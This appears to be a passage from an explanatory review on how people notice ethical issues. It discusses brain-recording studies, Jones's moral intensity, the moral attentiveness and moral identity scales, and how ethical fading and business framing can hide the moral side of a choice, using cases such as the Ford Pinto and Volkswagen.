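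The effect may also depend on the person. Yang, Luo and Zhang (2017), in *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, analyzed recordings from 27 adults in China. Three-character phrases appeared for 250 milliseconds each in a fast stream of scrambled characters, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a place name. The other phrases described acts that were immoral ("eating a person"), merely disgusting ("eating rotten meat") or neutral ("eating spaghetti"). Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire, partly about how much they care about harm to others.

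Yang and colleagues measured a response between 160 and 360 milliseconds after each phrase appeared. They split their small sample at the median for concern about harm. Among the 14 people who cared more, the response was larger for immoral phrases than for neutral ones. Among the 12 who cared less, it was not, but it was larger for disgusting phrases than for neutral ones, which the researchers could not explain. Across individuals, concern about harm correlated with the size of the moral effect at about .40, but this was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. The result is a reason to look for lasting differences in what people notice, but it is too fragile to establish that they exist.

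Yang and colleagues say the response occurs before readers fully process meaning, which is hard to reconcile with their own example. Neither "eating" nor "a person" is immoral on its own, so a reader has to combine the two to find anything wrong with "eating a person". The participants were also reading every phrase for its meaning, because they had to spot the place names. They responded to moral content without being asked to, but they were already paying close attention to the words.

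A more recent experiment used pictures and tried to draw attention away from them. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, recorded brain responses from 20 students in China while pictures of people harming or caring for others appeared for 300 milliseconds each. In some blocks, most pictures showed moral acts and an occasional one showed an immoral act. Other blocks reversed this. The brain responds distinctively when something breaks a pattern, even if the person is busy with another task. In one half of the experiment, students watched a small cross for changes in shape, and in the other they looked for a house or a forest among the pictures.

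The researchers compared responses to the same kind of picture when it was rare and when it was common, so that differences in color or shape between moral and immoral pictures would not affect the comparison. Between 100 and 250 milliseconds, immoral pictures drew a stronger response when they were rare (5.35 microvolts) than when they were common (4.87). The response to moral pictures was 5.05 microvolts in both cases. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, rare pictures of both kinds drew a stronger response. Neither result depended significantly on the students' task.

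Of the three recordings, this is the best evidence that people respond to such material without looking for it, but it is less clear that they were responding to morality. The immoral pictures scored 7.03 for harm on a nine-point scale and the moral ones 1.41. A picture of an attack might draw the early response because it is threatening or unpleasant, as might a picture of a snarling dog among puppies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they included no rare neutral pictures for comparison. They did not systematically ask the students afterwards whether they had noticed the moral content, and the students may well have, since the cross they were watching was in the middle of the pictures.

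In both the 2017 and 2026 studies, the researchers also chose which electrodes and time periods to analyze partly by looking at the averaged recordings, which makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* (2024) criticizes earlier recordings for small samples and for analyzing only preselected electrodes and periods. Its researchers tested 66 adults and used a method that determines from the data where and when responses differ. The exact timings from the word and picture experiments are best treated as provisional until someone repeats those experiments on that scale.

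### From a word to a situation

Even if moral words stand out, people rarely meet an ethical issue as a single word. They have to see that an ordinary fact, such as a worn brake or a patient's poor hearing, matters to someone's welfare. Leuthold, Filik and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Online processing of moral transgressions*, where they recorded people's brain activity as they read short everyday stories. Some stories contained morally acceptable or unacceptable information, and others contained information that did or did not fit general knowledge. Morally unacceptable information produced a distinct response starting at about 320 milliseconds. Readers can evidently detect a wrong quickly from the meaning of a passage, at least when the passage was written to contain one.

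That response depends on understanding the story, which takes more than perception. *Seeing wrongness* (2024), a paper in moral philosophy, similarly argues that thinking accounts for most of the evidence that people are attuned to morally important situations, although some of the processes involved are perceptual. If that is right, an experienced nurse may notice more on a ward than a visitor because she knows what the things they both see could mean for a patient.

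In the earlier example, the elderly patient's daughter whispers to the nurse, "Don't frighten him, just get him to sign." The word "just" is on the list that Gantman and Van Bavel used, but here it means "only". A nurse could read every word on that list when each is shown for 40 milliseconds and still not connect the form, the whisper and the missing hearing aid. Moral wording in a case description can draw attention to an issue, but this issue would exist without it.

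A quick reaction to signs of harm does not guarantee that a person will recognize an ethical issue. None of the experiments on flashed words or pictures tested whether people who react more strongly also notice more ethical issues in a complicated case. At Ford, Gioia felt uneasy about the photographs of the burned-out Pinto but filed them.

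## Which features of a situation make people notice

Gioia brought up the Pinto case at Ford because he saw a burned-out car, after the reports on his desk had failed to move him to do so. Whether people notice an ethical issue seems to depend partly on the issue itself and on how it reaches them. Many researchers who study this use a theory from *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991), by the management scholar Thomas Jones. Most earlier theories explained ethical decisions by the person and the organization. Jones added moral intensity, meaning the features of an issue that make its ethical side more important. He expected it to affect all four of Rest's components, beginning with sensitivity.

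Jones named six elements of moral intensity. The examples here vary the sale of the bicycle with the faulty brake.

| Element | Higher intensity | Lower intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Size of consequences: the total harm or benefit | The fault could throw the rider into traffic | The fault makes the brake squeak |
| Social consensus: how far people agree that the act is wrong | Hiding a dangerous fault | Asking slightly more than the bicycle is worth |
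| Probability: how likely the harm is | The brake slips whenever it rains | The brake has slipped once in ten years |
| Nearness in time: how soon the harm follows | The boy will ride home in the rain | The brake will fail in about three years |
| Closeness: how far the person identifies with the victim | The buyer is a neighbor's son | The buyer is a stranger in another city |
| Concentration of effect: how few people bear a given harm | One buyer loses $200 | Two hundred buyers lose $1 each |

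Jones treated these elements as facts about the issue. The brake is equally dangerous whether or not the seller thinks about it. Morris and McDonald (2013), in *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments*, a reprint of a 1995 article, objected that people respond to the intensity they perceive. This makes noticing hard to study, because someone who rates a harm as serious has already noticed it. A link between high ratings and noticing is therefore weak evidence of what caused the noticing. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the facts of a case and record what people mention unprompted.

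### Consequences, consensus and competition

Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver ran an experiment in 2000 with professionals in competitive intelligence, whose job is to gather information about rival companies. The researchers assumed that people take in only part of what is in front of them and favor what is vivid, stands out or fits a category they often use.

Each respondent read a case about either hiring or a mystery shopper (a person who poses as a customer). Respondents imagined themselves as the main character and listed the issues that this character would consider important. Two coders independently marked whether the answers included ethical or legal issues, with reliabilities of .89 and .93. The researchers varied how serious the consequences were and whether the case used words such as "integrity", "propriety" and "misrepresentation" or neutral wording.

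Jordan reports that awareness was higher when the consequences were larger (β = .26), when respondents perceived more social consensus (β = .28) and when the context was more competitive (β = .17). These effects are modest. A β of .26 means that awareness rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. Moral wording had no reliable effect across the two cases.

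Jordan lists only the consequences and the wording as things the researchers varied, so the result for consequences is the most likely to be causal. For consensus, causation could run the other way, because people who see an ethical problem may assume others would see it too.

The researchers had predicted that competition would lower awareness. Jordan suggests that it may instead make people more alert to danger. The scoring could also explain the result, because it counted legal issues as moral ones. A respondent who thought only about the risk of a lawsuit would have scored as aware, and fierce competition gives people more reason to worry about lawsuits.

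Jordan thinks that a few moral words may have been too weak to make respondents see the case in moral terms. Sparks (2014), in *A social cognitive explanation of situational and individual effects on moral sensitivity*, tested the effects of issue intensity and priming with moral content in an experiment. He concluded that people recognize moral issues better when moral ideas come to mind more easily. The null result from 2000 is also not evidence that euphemisms are harmless, because hiding an issue with words may have a stronger effect than pointing to it.

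### Harm and broken rules

People can notice a moral issue because someone gets hurt or because someone breaks a norm, a rule that most people accept. Reynolds examined these triggers separately in two studies of managers, published in 2006. He also measured how much the managers favored judging acts by their results (utilitarianism) and by rules and duties (formalism). Formalist managers took both harm and broken norms as signs of a moral issue, while utilitarian managers responded only to harm.

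Suppose a manager phones a rival firm, pretends to be a student writing a thesis, and obtains a price list that the firm was about to publish anyway. The lie breaks a norm but does almost no harm. If Reynolds is right, a formalist colleague would tend to see an ethical issue in the call, but a utilitarian colleague would not. Both would tend to see an ethical issue if the manager ended a contract as its terms allowed and a small supplier went bankrupt as a result.

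Reynolds relied on ratings of a situation's ethical side. A utilitarian who gives the phone call a low rating may have missed the lie, or may have noticed it and decided that a harmless lie is not an ethical matter. In the second case, the two colleagues noticed the same thing but disagree about what ethics covers. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking managers to describe the call in their own words, before any mention of ethics, and checking who brings up the lie.

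### Which elements researchers have changed

A second experiment with free answers supports the result for harm. Sims and Bingham (2017), in *The Moderating Effect of Religiosity on the Relation Between Moral Intensity and Moral Awareness*, recruited members of a Protestant church and parents at a Catholic school in Florida for what they called a survey of social issues. Respondents first read a harmless story about a grocery checkout line, then four test cases, two with smaller harms and two with larger ones. The amount of misspent money, for example, was either $200 or $5,000. After each case, they answered an open question about the relevant issues.

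The 303 people with scores for both kinds of case raised something moral in about 66% of the milder cases and 72% of the more serious ones. The difference is statistically reliable but small, perhaps because the versions were too similar. When 136 business students rated the harm from 1 to 3, the milder versions averaged 2.24 and the more serious ones 2.45.

Sims and Bingham, like Reynolds, asked whether a person's outlook changes the effect. People for whom religion was an end in itself, rather than a source of comfort or company, raised moral issues more often at both levels of harm. Sims and Bingham conclude that such people notice moral issues at lower levels of intensity. Their figures support a general link between this outlook and noticing, but don't clearly show that the link is stronger for smaller harms. The slopes were .21 for smaller harms and .14 for larger ones, each with a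 standard error of .06, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Naudé and Bornman (2026), in *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, found a much stronger relationship, but did not vary the cases experimentally. They analysed answers from 120 final-year students in South Africa, in fields such as physiotherapy and audiology, who had each read 12 cases. Two bioethicists later rated the cases on Jones's six elements. The more intense a case was, the more students described its ethical concerns adequately (a correlation of .81). Intensity was not clearly linked to how many students picked a relevant principle, such as confidentiality, from a list of ten (−.10). In one case, 95.5% of students described the concerns adequately but only 28.5% picked a relevant principle.

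The correlation of .81 is based on only 12 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .4 to .95. The cases also differed in many ways besides intensity, and the ethical issues may simply have been more obvious in the more intense ones. The correlation is a reason to run experiments on the other five elements, but it cannot replace those experiments.

Morris and McDonald tried to change all six elements in an experiment with 182 students. In their three cases, a bicycle company considers paying a bribe, a factory considers pouring solvents down a storm drain, and a bookstore promises a delivery date that it may miss. The students rated each element, and only three of the changes affected the ratings as intended. Students saw harm as more likely when the book had a 30% chance of arriving on time than when it had a 75% chance. They felt closer to the victims when the pollution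 was local, and they saw the harm as more concentrated when the customer was a single student instead of a state agency.

The other changes did not affect students' ratings as intended. Students who read that the pollution would do harm immediately did not rate the harm as nearer in time than students who read that it would take decades. A bribe of $800,000 led to slightly lower ratings of the costs than a bribe of $100,000, possibly because the company's profits were also higher with the larger bribe.

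Two further problems limit what this experiment can show. Morris and McDonald asked what the companies should do, which tests judgment rather than noticing. They also based their main analysis on the students' ratings rather than on which version each student had read, so they lost the advantage of having changed the facts. Perceived consensus was the strongest of the six elements in all three cases, but students rated it by responding to statements such as "Most people would agree that the current practice is wrong", which comes close to asking for their own judgment again.

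Consensus is also hard to vary on its own. *The context of AI transformation*, a study of how people judge the ethics of AI tools, left it out partly because it may not suit written scenarios. Sims and Bingham describe a 1997 study in which perceived consensus also rose when Harrington made the consequences more serious. They also cite a 2008 experiment in which Tsalikis and two colleagues varied all six elements. Size, probability and nearness in time accounted for 75% of the variance in moral intensity, which left 25% for consensus, closeness and concentration together.

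The broadest review ranks social consensus higher. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers by the effects they reported on awareness, judgment, intention and behavior. Only size of consequences and social consensus had consistent positive links with these outcomes. The table compares their overall verdicts with the experimental evidence described here.

| Element | Effect on noticing when researchers changed it | Did Morris and McDonald's change register? | Kusyk and Schwartz, all four outcomes |
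|---|---|---|---|
| Size of consequences | Higher awareness in two experiments | No | Consistent |
| Social consensus | No separate test | No | Consistent |
| Probability | No separate test | Yes | Moderate |
| Nearness in time | No separate test | No | Moderate |
| Closeness | No separate test | Yes | Weak |
| Concentration of effect | No separate test | Yes | Moderate |

There is fairly good evidence that larger consequences make people more likely to notice an ethical issue, though the effect is modest. Social consensus may well matter too, but much of its apparent effect could come from people projecting their own view onto others. The overall conclusion about the remaining four elements covers judgment and behavior as well as noticing, so it doesn't settle whether they help people notice.

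### Forty cents from every customer

An invented case illustrates why a large harm can go unnoticed. Maya works for a phone company with 1.5 million customers. One morning she reads a complaint from a retired man the company overcharged by $600. She feels bad for him and arranges a refund before lunch. That afternoon she approves a software update with 30 changes, one of which reads "Call length rounds up to the next full minute." Customers' contracts promise billing by the second. The change will cost the average customer 40 cents a month, which adds up to $7.2 million a year, or 12,000 times what the retired man lost.

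Both harms are certain, both appear on a monthly bill, and all the customers are strangers to Maya. The update ranks far higher on size and far lower on concentration. Jones did not specify how to combine the six elements, so his theory does not predict which of the two she is more likely to notice.

The experiments on size do not settle the matter either. Sims and Bingham's respondents read that $5,000 had gone astray, but Maya's screen does not show the $7.2 million total. She would have to work it out, and she has no reason to unless she already suspects that something is wrong. Customers are unlikely to alert her, since few people check their bills for a 40-cent discrepancy. By contrast, the retired man's $600 reached her already totalled and linked to a particular person.

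It may be right to refund the man first, because $600 could be a month's food for him and nobody will miss 40 cents, but Maya did not weigh the two harms and choose. That reasoning also doesn't apply when many people share a small risk of a grave harm. If a cheaper filter at a power station raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000 for each of two million people, about ten of them will die of it every year, though nobody can say which ten.

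Maya could have caught the problem without any arithmetic, because the contract says "second" and the update says "minute". Reynolds's results suggest that a formalist colleague, who responds to broken rules as well as to harm, would be more likely to see that mismatch as an ethical issue. To help a colleague who responds only to harm notice the issue, the company could print the yearly total for all customers beside every price change.

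## People who notice more: moral attentiveness and moral identity

If ten employees of Maya's phone company read the same list of software changes, one might stop at the rounding rule while the other nine read on. That person may know the contracts better. But psychologists have also looked for lasting differences in how readily people notice ethical issues, mostly with two questionnaires. One measures moral attentiveness, which is how habitually someone notices and thinks about ethics, and the other measures moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to their self-image.

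### A habit of seeing ethics

Reynolds (2008), in *Moral attentiveness*, describes people who "chronically" perceive and consider morality in their experiences. *The (Un)Happy Moralist?* (Taher, Goutallier and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the theory of attention that the word "chronically" comes from. In this theory, something can catch a person's attention because it stands out from its surroundings, is vivid, or is something the person has ideas ready for making sense of. Most ideas are ready only briefly, after something has brought them to mind, but a few are ready nearly all the time. Reynolds proposed that for some people these include moral ideas.

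His scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven are about perceiving ethical matters in daily life, such as "I frequently encounter ethical situations", and five are about reflecting on them, such as "I like to think about ethics". Auburn University's *Moral Attentiveness Self-Assessment* reproduces all 12, but its scoring key seems to swap two perceptual statements with two reflective ones, so the total is probably more reliable than the two subtotals.

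Reynolds tested the scale in five studies with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Attentiveness was associated with how people recalled and reported their own and other people's morally relevant behavior. It was also associated with moral awareness and moral behavior.

There is little evidence for a clean division in which the perceptual part predicts what people notice and the reflective part predicts what they do about it. *A Social Cognitive Perspective on the Relationships Between Ethics Education, Moral Attentiveness* links education in business ethics to higher scores on both parts. In China, a translation of the scale produced the same two parts, and the link between a preference for rules and unethical decisions depended on people's reflective scores. *The Influence of Morality-Based Individual Differences and Interpersonal Power*, a two-study dissertation, reports that attentiveness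 and awareness of the situation both contributed to ethical decisions.

The perceptual statements also measure how often people face dilemmas and temptations, in addition to how readily they notice them. Asked whether they face several ethical dilemmas in a typical day, an emergency doctor may truthfully agree and a piano tuner disagree. Their scores would differ even if both noticed every dilemma they faced. Another statement reads, "I often have to choose between doing what's right and doing something that's wrong." A salesman who feels tempted every month to pad his expenses should agree with it. A colleague who has never thought of padding hers has no such choice to report, so she gets a lower score.

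### Nine traits and ten statements

In *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, Aquino and Reed (2002) began by asking 228 business students at the University of Delaware to list the traits of a moral person. They condensed 376 answers into 19 traits and kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind.

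In the test, respondents picture someone with these traits and imagine how that person would think, feel and act. They then rate ten statements, none of which contains the word "moral". The nine traits need not be the ones a respondent values most. Aquino and Reed assume that moral ideas are connected in memory, so that if someone values loyalty more, for example, thinking about honesty and kindness also brings loyalty to mind.

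Half of the statements measure internalization, or how much the traits matter to a person's private sense of self. The other half measure symbolization, or how much the person displays the traits to others.

| Scale | Part | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral attentiveness | Perceptual | "In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas." |
| Moral attentiveness | Reflective | "I often reflect on the moral aspects of my decisions." |
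| Moral identity | Internalization | "I strongly desire to have these characteristics." |
| Moral identity | Symbolization | "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics." |

Aquino and Reed checked the scale against several measures that are hard to fake. In a reaction-time task, 124 students sorted moral words together with words for themselves. Those with higher internalization scores tended to make the pairing faster (a correlation of .33), but symbolization had no reliable link with speed. In another study, 160 high school students in Florida wrote descriptions of themselves for a class, two months after filling in the questionnaire. The moral content of their descriptions correlated at .39 with internalization and .28 with symbolization. This result is relevant to noticing because nobody had prompted the students to mention morality.

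Their teacher then set up a box for food donations and secretly noted who gave. Of the 145 students, 54% donated. Internalization correlated at .25 with giving anything and at .28 with the number of cans, while symbolization predicted neither. After adjustment for age, sex and susceptibility to influence, internalization still predicted the number of cans. Its link with giving anything fell just short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance, although Aquino and Reed count it as significant.

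Symbolization did predict self-reported volunteering among 330 Delaware alumni. It may therefore predict what people say about their good deeds better than what they do. *Having versus doing* (Gotowiec and van Mastrigt, 2019) compared the two parts of moral identity in Denmark, but both of its studies relied on self-report, so they cannot settle this.

Internalization has a different weakness. Delaware alumni averaged 4.6 out of 5 on it, so the scale mostly separates people who agree that kindness and honesty matter from people who strongly agree. When 148 students retook the test after four to six weeks, their two internalization scores correlated at only .49. Aquino and Reed see this as evidence that moral identity shifts with the situation. It could also be measurement error, since a slightly different answer can change a person's rank a lot when nearly everyone scores close to the top.

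Researchers now study moral identity far outside the United States. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026) examines gender, age and cultural differences in both parts of moral identity across 67 countries. If such comparisons use the original nine traits, they depend on a list from a single American campus. Even Americans disagreed about how necessary some of those traits are for being a moral person. When Aquino and Reed asked three further groups to rate them, "honest" averaged 4.8 out of 5 and "hardworking" 3.5.

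### From self-image to attention

In *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior*, Aquino, Freeman and colleagues (2009) explain how a moral self-image could affect what people do. The same explanation can be extended to what people notice. A person has many self-images, such as parent, student or good negotiator, but can keep only a few in mind at once. The ones that matter most to the person come to mind most easily. While a self-image is in mind, it influences how the person interprets information and which goals seem important.

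Suppose the woman selling her bicycle habitually thinks of herself as honest. When the boy asks how it rides, the idea of honesty is already active in her mind, so the slipping brake stands out as something an honest person would mention. If she is thinking of herself as a shrewd seller, she may focus on the paint and the price instead.

This account implies that a situation can make a person's moral self-image less prominent in their mind. Aquino and colleagues tested the idea with 55 business students who prepared to play a manager in a salary negotiation. The manager knew that the job would disappear in six months, but the candidate did not, and would accept lower pay in return for a promise of stability. Some students could win $100 by negotiating the lowest salary, and the others could win it in a random draw. Before the supposed negotiation, they ranked five descriptions, including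 "a moral person" and "a clever person", by how well each fit them at that moment.

Students competing for the prize gave "a moral person" an average score of 2.91, on a scale where 5 is the best fit, compared with 3.75 among those in the draw. The drop occurred mainly among students with a strong moral identity, who also became more willing to lie. Aquino and colleagues conclude that the incentive made moral identity come to mind less readily.

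A ranking is an awkward way to show this because "clever" can move up the list only if something else moves down, and a contest over salaries gives people a good reason to call themselves clever. A student could have had honesty just as much in mind as before and still have ranked it lower. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, cite the experiment to support their view that incentives can hide the ethical side of a choice. The result fits that view, but the students were asked how they saw themselves, not whether they saw an ethical issue in deceiving the candidate.

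In a second experiment, 112 pairs of students actually negotiated, and 22% of the managers lied outright about job security. Among managers with a strong moral identity, lying was more common when the prize depended on performance. Among the rest, the type of prize made no clear difference. This pattern barely reached statistical significance (7.82, where 7.81 was needed), so it needs to be tested again with a larger sample. All the managers had shown beforehand that they knew the candidate was unaware of what would happen to the job, but the experiment cannot show whether those who lied had lost sight of the ethical issue or saw it and wanted the money.

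### What a correlation of .22 means

In 1992, the psychologists William Damon and Daniel Hart wrote that the centrality of morality to the self "may be the single most powerful determiner" of whether people act on their moral judgments. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior, which means that identity accounts for about 5% of the variance in behavior.

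With a correlation of .22, the person with the stronger moral identity would also behave better in about 57 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 if identity and behavior were unrelated. The last column of the table gives this figure for different kinds of study, assuming that both identity and behavior follow a bell curve.

| Studies | Correlation | Correct guesses per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
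| All 111 studies | .22 | 57 |
| Identity and behavior both self-reported | .25 | 58 |
| Identity self-reported, behavior observed or reported by others | .21 | 57 |
| Implicit measures of identity, or priming | .11 | 54 |
| Individualistic cultures | .23 | 57 |
| Collectivistic cultures | .14 | 54 |

A test that raises the number of correct guesses from 50 to 57 would be of very little use to an employer. The effect is real, but no larger than the link Wu and Liu found between moral reasoning and ethical behavior. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological traits do.

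When the same person fills in both questionnaires, a habit of giving favorable answers can make identity and behavior look more closely related than they are. Judging by the second and third rows, this problem, called shared method, seems to have inflated the correlation only a little, from .21 to .25. The correlation was somewhat lower, at .17, when researchers observed the behavior directly, perhaps because a single observed act is a poor sample of how someone usually behaves.

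The fourth row is harder to reconcile with the theory that moral identity works by coming readily to mind. Reaction-time tests and tasks that bring morality to mind (priming) come closest to what the theory describes, yet they had the weakest links with behavior. However, only ten studies used these methods, and six of them used priming, which may have too small or brief an effect to change behavior much. The cultural difference is also uncertain, because it is based on ten studies from collectivistic cultures and was only marginally significant.

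A second meta-analysis covers moral emotions, which Rest included in his definition of sensitivity. In *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019) found that moral identity had a correlation of .38 with measures of the emotions people generally have, and .24 with measures of what they feel on a particular occasion. Noticing an ethical issue also happens on a particular occasion, so the lower figure is more relevant here, although it concerns feeling rather than recognition.

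### Does either scale predict noticing?

Hertz and Krettenauer divided moral behavior into helping others, refraining from harm, and following the ethical standards of a profession or organization. They did not include recognizing an ethical issue as an outcome, and behavior alone does not show whether someone noticed one, as with the silent bicycle seller.

Few studies directly measure whether people recognize ethical issues. The most direct evidence for attentiveness is the association with moral awareness that Reynolds reported. His earlier studies of managers, in *Moral awareness and ethical predispositions* (2006), also examined recognition, but compared people by their preference for rules or results. Sims and Bingham's findings on religious outlook suggest that some people notice ethical issues more than others, but they don't show that either of the two scales measures this difference.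 The brain recordings of people who differed in concern about harm add little. The evidence for moral identity is more indirect. The Florida students' essays show that some people think of moral traits when they describe themselves, but those people may not be quicker to see an ethical issue in a billing rule.

The attentiveness scale also has a problem with cueing. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* criticizes questionnaires that use the words "ethical" or "moral", including the 2008 questionnaire. Someone who has just rated 12 statements about ethics will probably look for ethics in whatever comes next.

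A more informative study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2. They could fill in both scales among many other questionnaires. A month later, they could read Maya's list of 30 changes, supposedly for a study of office software, and write down what they would raise with a manager. If people who scored higher on moral attentiveness mentioned the rounding rule more often, that scale would predict noticing. Researchers could then follow up on what participants did next to see whether noticing led to action.

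### Good answers and good conduct

Both scales rely on self-report, so they share the drawbacks of the nursing questionnaires, including that people can answer in ways that make them look good. Bock and Tufte (2023) object that many measures of moral identity list only or mostly moral traits. Few people will say they don't want to be kind, so asking them to choose between being kind, successful, funny and independent would reveal more about what matters most to them.

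Aquino and Reed measured this wish to look good with an impression management scale, which correlated at .18 with internalization and .26 with symbolization. Those correlations are small, but so is the .22 correlation between moral identity and behavior that researchers are trying to explain. When Aquino and Reed adjusted for impression management in the alumni study, both parts of moral identity still predicted self-reported volunteering, so the wish to look good does not fully explain that link.

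A high score may also reflect a wish to be moral that gives way when acting morally requires a sacrifice. Hertz and Krettenauer describe experiments by Daniel Batson and his colleagues in which people tried to keep a moral self-image while avoiding that sacrifice. In research on moral licensing, people sometimes felt freer to behave badly after confirming that they were good. The pooled correlation is positive, so these effects evidently do not cancel out the benefits of a moral identity, but they may help explain why the correlation is so small.

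Attentiveness may have a downside. Taher and colleagues gave both scales to 149 psychology students in Australia. Students with a stronger moral identity generally reported higher well-being. More attentive students ruminated more (dwelt repeatedly on distressing matters) and did worse on some measures of well-being. In a second study, 118 people kept a diary for 14 days and ruminated more on days when they were more attentive than usual.

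The diary is the stronger evidence because it compares people with themselves, which rules out lasting differences in temperament or occupation. But it cannot show which came first, and a quarrel with a friend could make someone both think about right and wrong and lie awake that night. Some of the link may also come from the wording, since anyone who agrees with "I often find myself pondering about ethical issues" is already reporting frequent pondering. Taher and colleagues call their research exploratory and did not preregister their analyses.

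It is still uncertain whether attentive people act better. Reynolds found a link, and Taher and colleagues cite workplace studies in which attentive employees behaved badly less often and were less likely to withhold information that could solve a problem. But Bollich (2015) warns that self-reports are an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behavior, and that laboratory behavior may not match everyday behavior. The school food drive study avoided both problems by recording, without students' knowledge, what they did in their own classroom. A similar study of attentiveness could check whether people who say they face ethical dilemmas every day also speak up about them.

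## How framing hides the ethical side of a choice

A person who usually notices ethical issues can still see a particular choice as a matter of money, engineering or law. A few months after regulators caught Volkswagen programming its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, the company's chief executive, Matthias Müller, described the affair as a technical problem. When an interviewer raised its ethics, he answered, "I cannot understand why you say that." Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, use the remark to introduce decision frames, the kinds of decision a person takes a choice to be, such as a business or an ethical one. Müller may have been unable to see the ethical side of the fraud, or he may have seen it and chosen his words carefully, since the scandal cost Volkswagen $4.3 billion in penalties. Most of the evidence on framing leaves the same two possibilities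 open.

### From a cue to a choice

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick developed the idea of ethical fading, in which a person loses sight of the ethical side of a choice while attending to other aspects. The steps behind it come from a broader theory of decisions. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* (Weber, Kopelman and Messick, 2004) starts from James March's proposal that people decide by asking themselves, often without realizing it, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" People first identify the kind of situation by comparing it with familiar ones, using cues such as the setting, the people involved and the label that someone in authority has given it. The kind of situation they think they are in brings certain rules to mind, and they choose by those rules.

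Maya, who approved the rounding rule at the phone company, could have gone through these steps in a few seconds. The list of 30 changes comes from the engineers and has a column for test results, so she takes it for a technical review, where the rule is to approve whatever passed its tests. She sees that the rounding rule passed and moves on. She never decides that overcharging customers is acceptable, because a technical review doesn't include asking who pays more. If the same line had come from the complaints department, she might have asked that first.

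Some evidence suggests that frames change what people consider. *It's Just Business* reports a pretest in which two coders rated what 100 people had written under a business or an ethical frame. People given the business frame wrote more about costs and benefits and less about other people.

People who write less about others may still be aware of them, however. According to Rees and colleagues, theorists disagree about whether someone can hold a business frame and an ethical frame at once. Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage (2011), in *Ethical Blindness*, compare frames to the drawing that people can see as a vase or as two faces, but never as both at once. They think people can still switch between frames, and that the danger is getting stuck in one, which they call rigid framing. The comparison may be too strict, since a doctor can discuss the price of a treatment and the patient's fear of it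 in one sentence. If frames can mix like this, a person using a business frame might still notice the ethical side but give it less weight.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, trace fading to self-deception and name four things that make self-deception easier. The first is euphemism, as when the woman selling her bicycle calls the slipping brake "a bit worn". The second is a series of small steps, each hardly worse than the one before. The third is misjudging causes. If the boy who bought the bicycle falls in the rain, the seller may blame the weather or his riding and overlook her own silence. The fourth is the limit of one's own viewpoint, because she knows what the money means to her but can only guess what the fall would mean to him.

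Evidence for the four is uneven. For example, the moral wording that Butterfield and his colleagues tested had no reliable effect on awareness. Tenbrunsel and Messick's definition of self-deception is also a problem, because it includes people who have noticed the ethical issue. They describe self-deception as acting selfishly while "falsely believing that one's moral principles were upheld". A seller who tells herself that she has been honest has at least thought about honesty, yet the theory groups her with a seller who thinks only about the price and doesn't notice the issue.

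### A fine that reduced cooperation

The main experimental support comes from *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), which includes the pollution dilemma that Jordan cited as the only evidence linking moral sensitivity to behavior. Participants acted as plant managers in an industry that emits toxic gases and may face legislation to limit them. They decided how far to honor an agreement to run expensive pollution-control equipment. Any one plant saves money by breaking the agreement, but everyone is worse off if all the plants break it. Some participants learned that they would face a modest fine for breaking it, and others that there would be no fine.

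In two studies, a weak fine reduced cooperation, even though on a simple economic view it should increase compliance by making cheating slightly less profitable. The second study suggested a reason. People who faced a fine were more likely than those who did not to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one.

Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this with two effects. The signaling effect is that the fine influences what kind of decision people think they face. The processing effect is that people with a business frame consider how large the fine is and how likely an inspector is to catch them, while people with an ethical frame do not. A third study supported the processing effect.

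Here is an invented example of how the two effects combine. Suppose that switching off the equipment saves a plant $10,000, the fine is $20,000, and the chance of being caught is 1 in 20. The expected fine is then $1,000, so a manager with a business frame expects to gain $9,000 by cheating. If the fine rises to $400,000, the expected fine is $20,000, and the same manager complies. A manager with an ethical frame may comply with no fine at all. On this account, the worst policy is a fine large enough to make compliance look like a business matter but small enough to leave cheating profitable.

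Tenbrunsel later reported, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as an ethical one behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business one. If the frame caused the whole difference, a fine that moved 20 people in every 100 from an ethical to a business frame would lead to about ten more people cheating.

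But the researchers measured how managers framed the choice instead of assigning them a frame, and a manager who means to cheat has a reason to call the choice a business decision. The fine changed both the labels and the behavior, but it may have affected the behavior separately from the labels. For example, managers may have taken the fine as a sign that other plants were likely to cheat, which would make honoring the agreement look pointless.

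Another drawback of measuring frames this way is that a list containing the word "ethical" is itself a cue. This complicates a finding by Rees and colleagues, who report that 96% of participants called the decision either business or ethical, although the list also offered legal, environmental, personal and "other". They take this as a sign that the two frames dominate.

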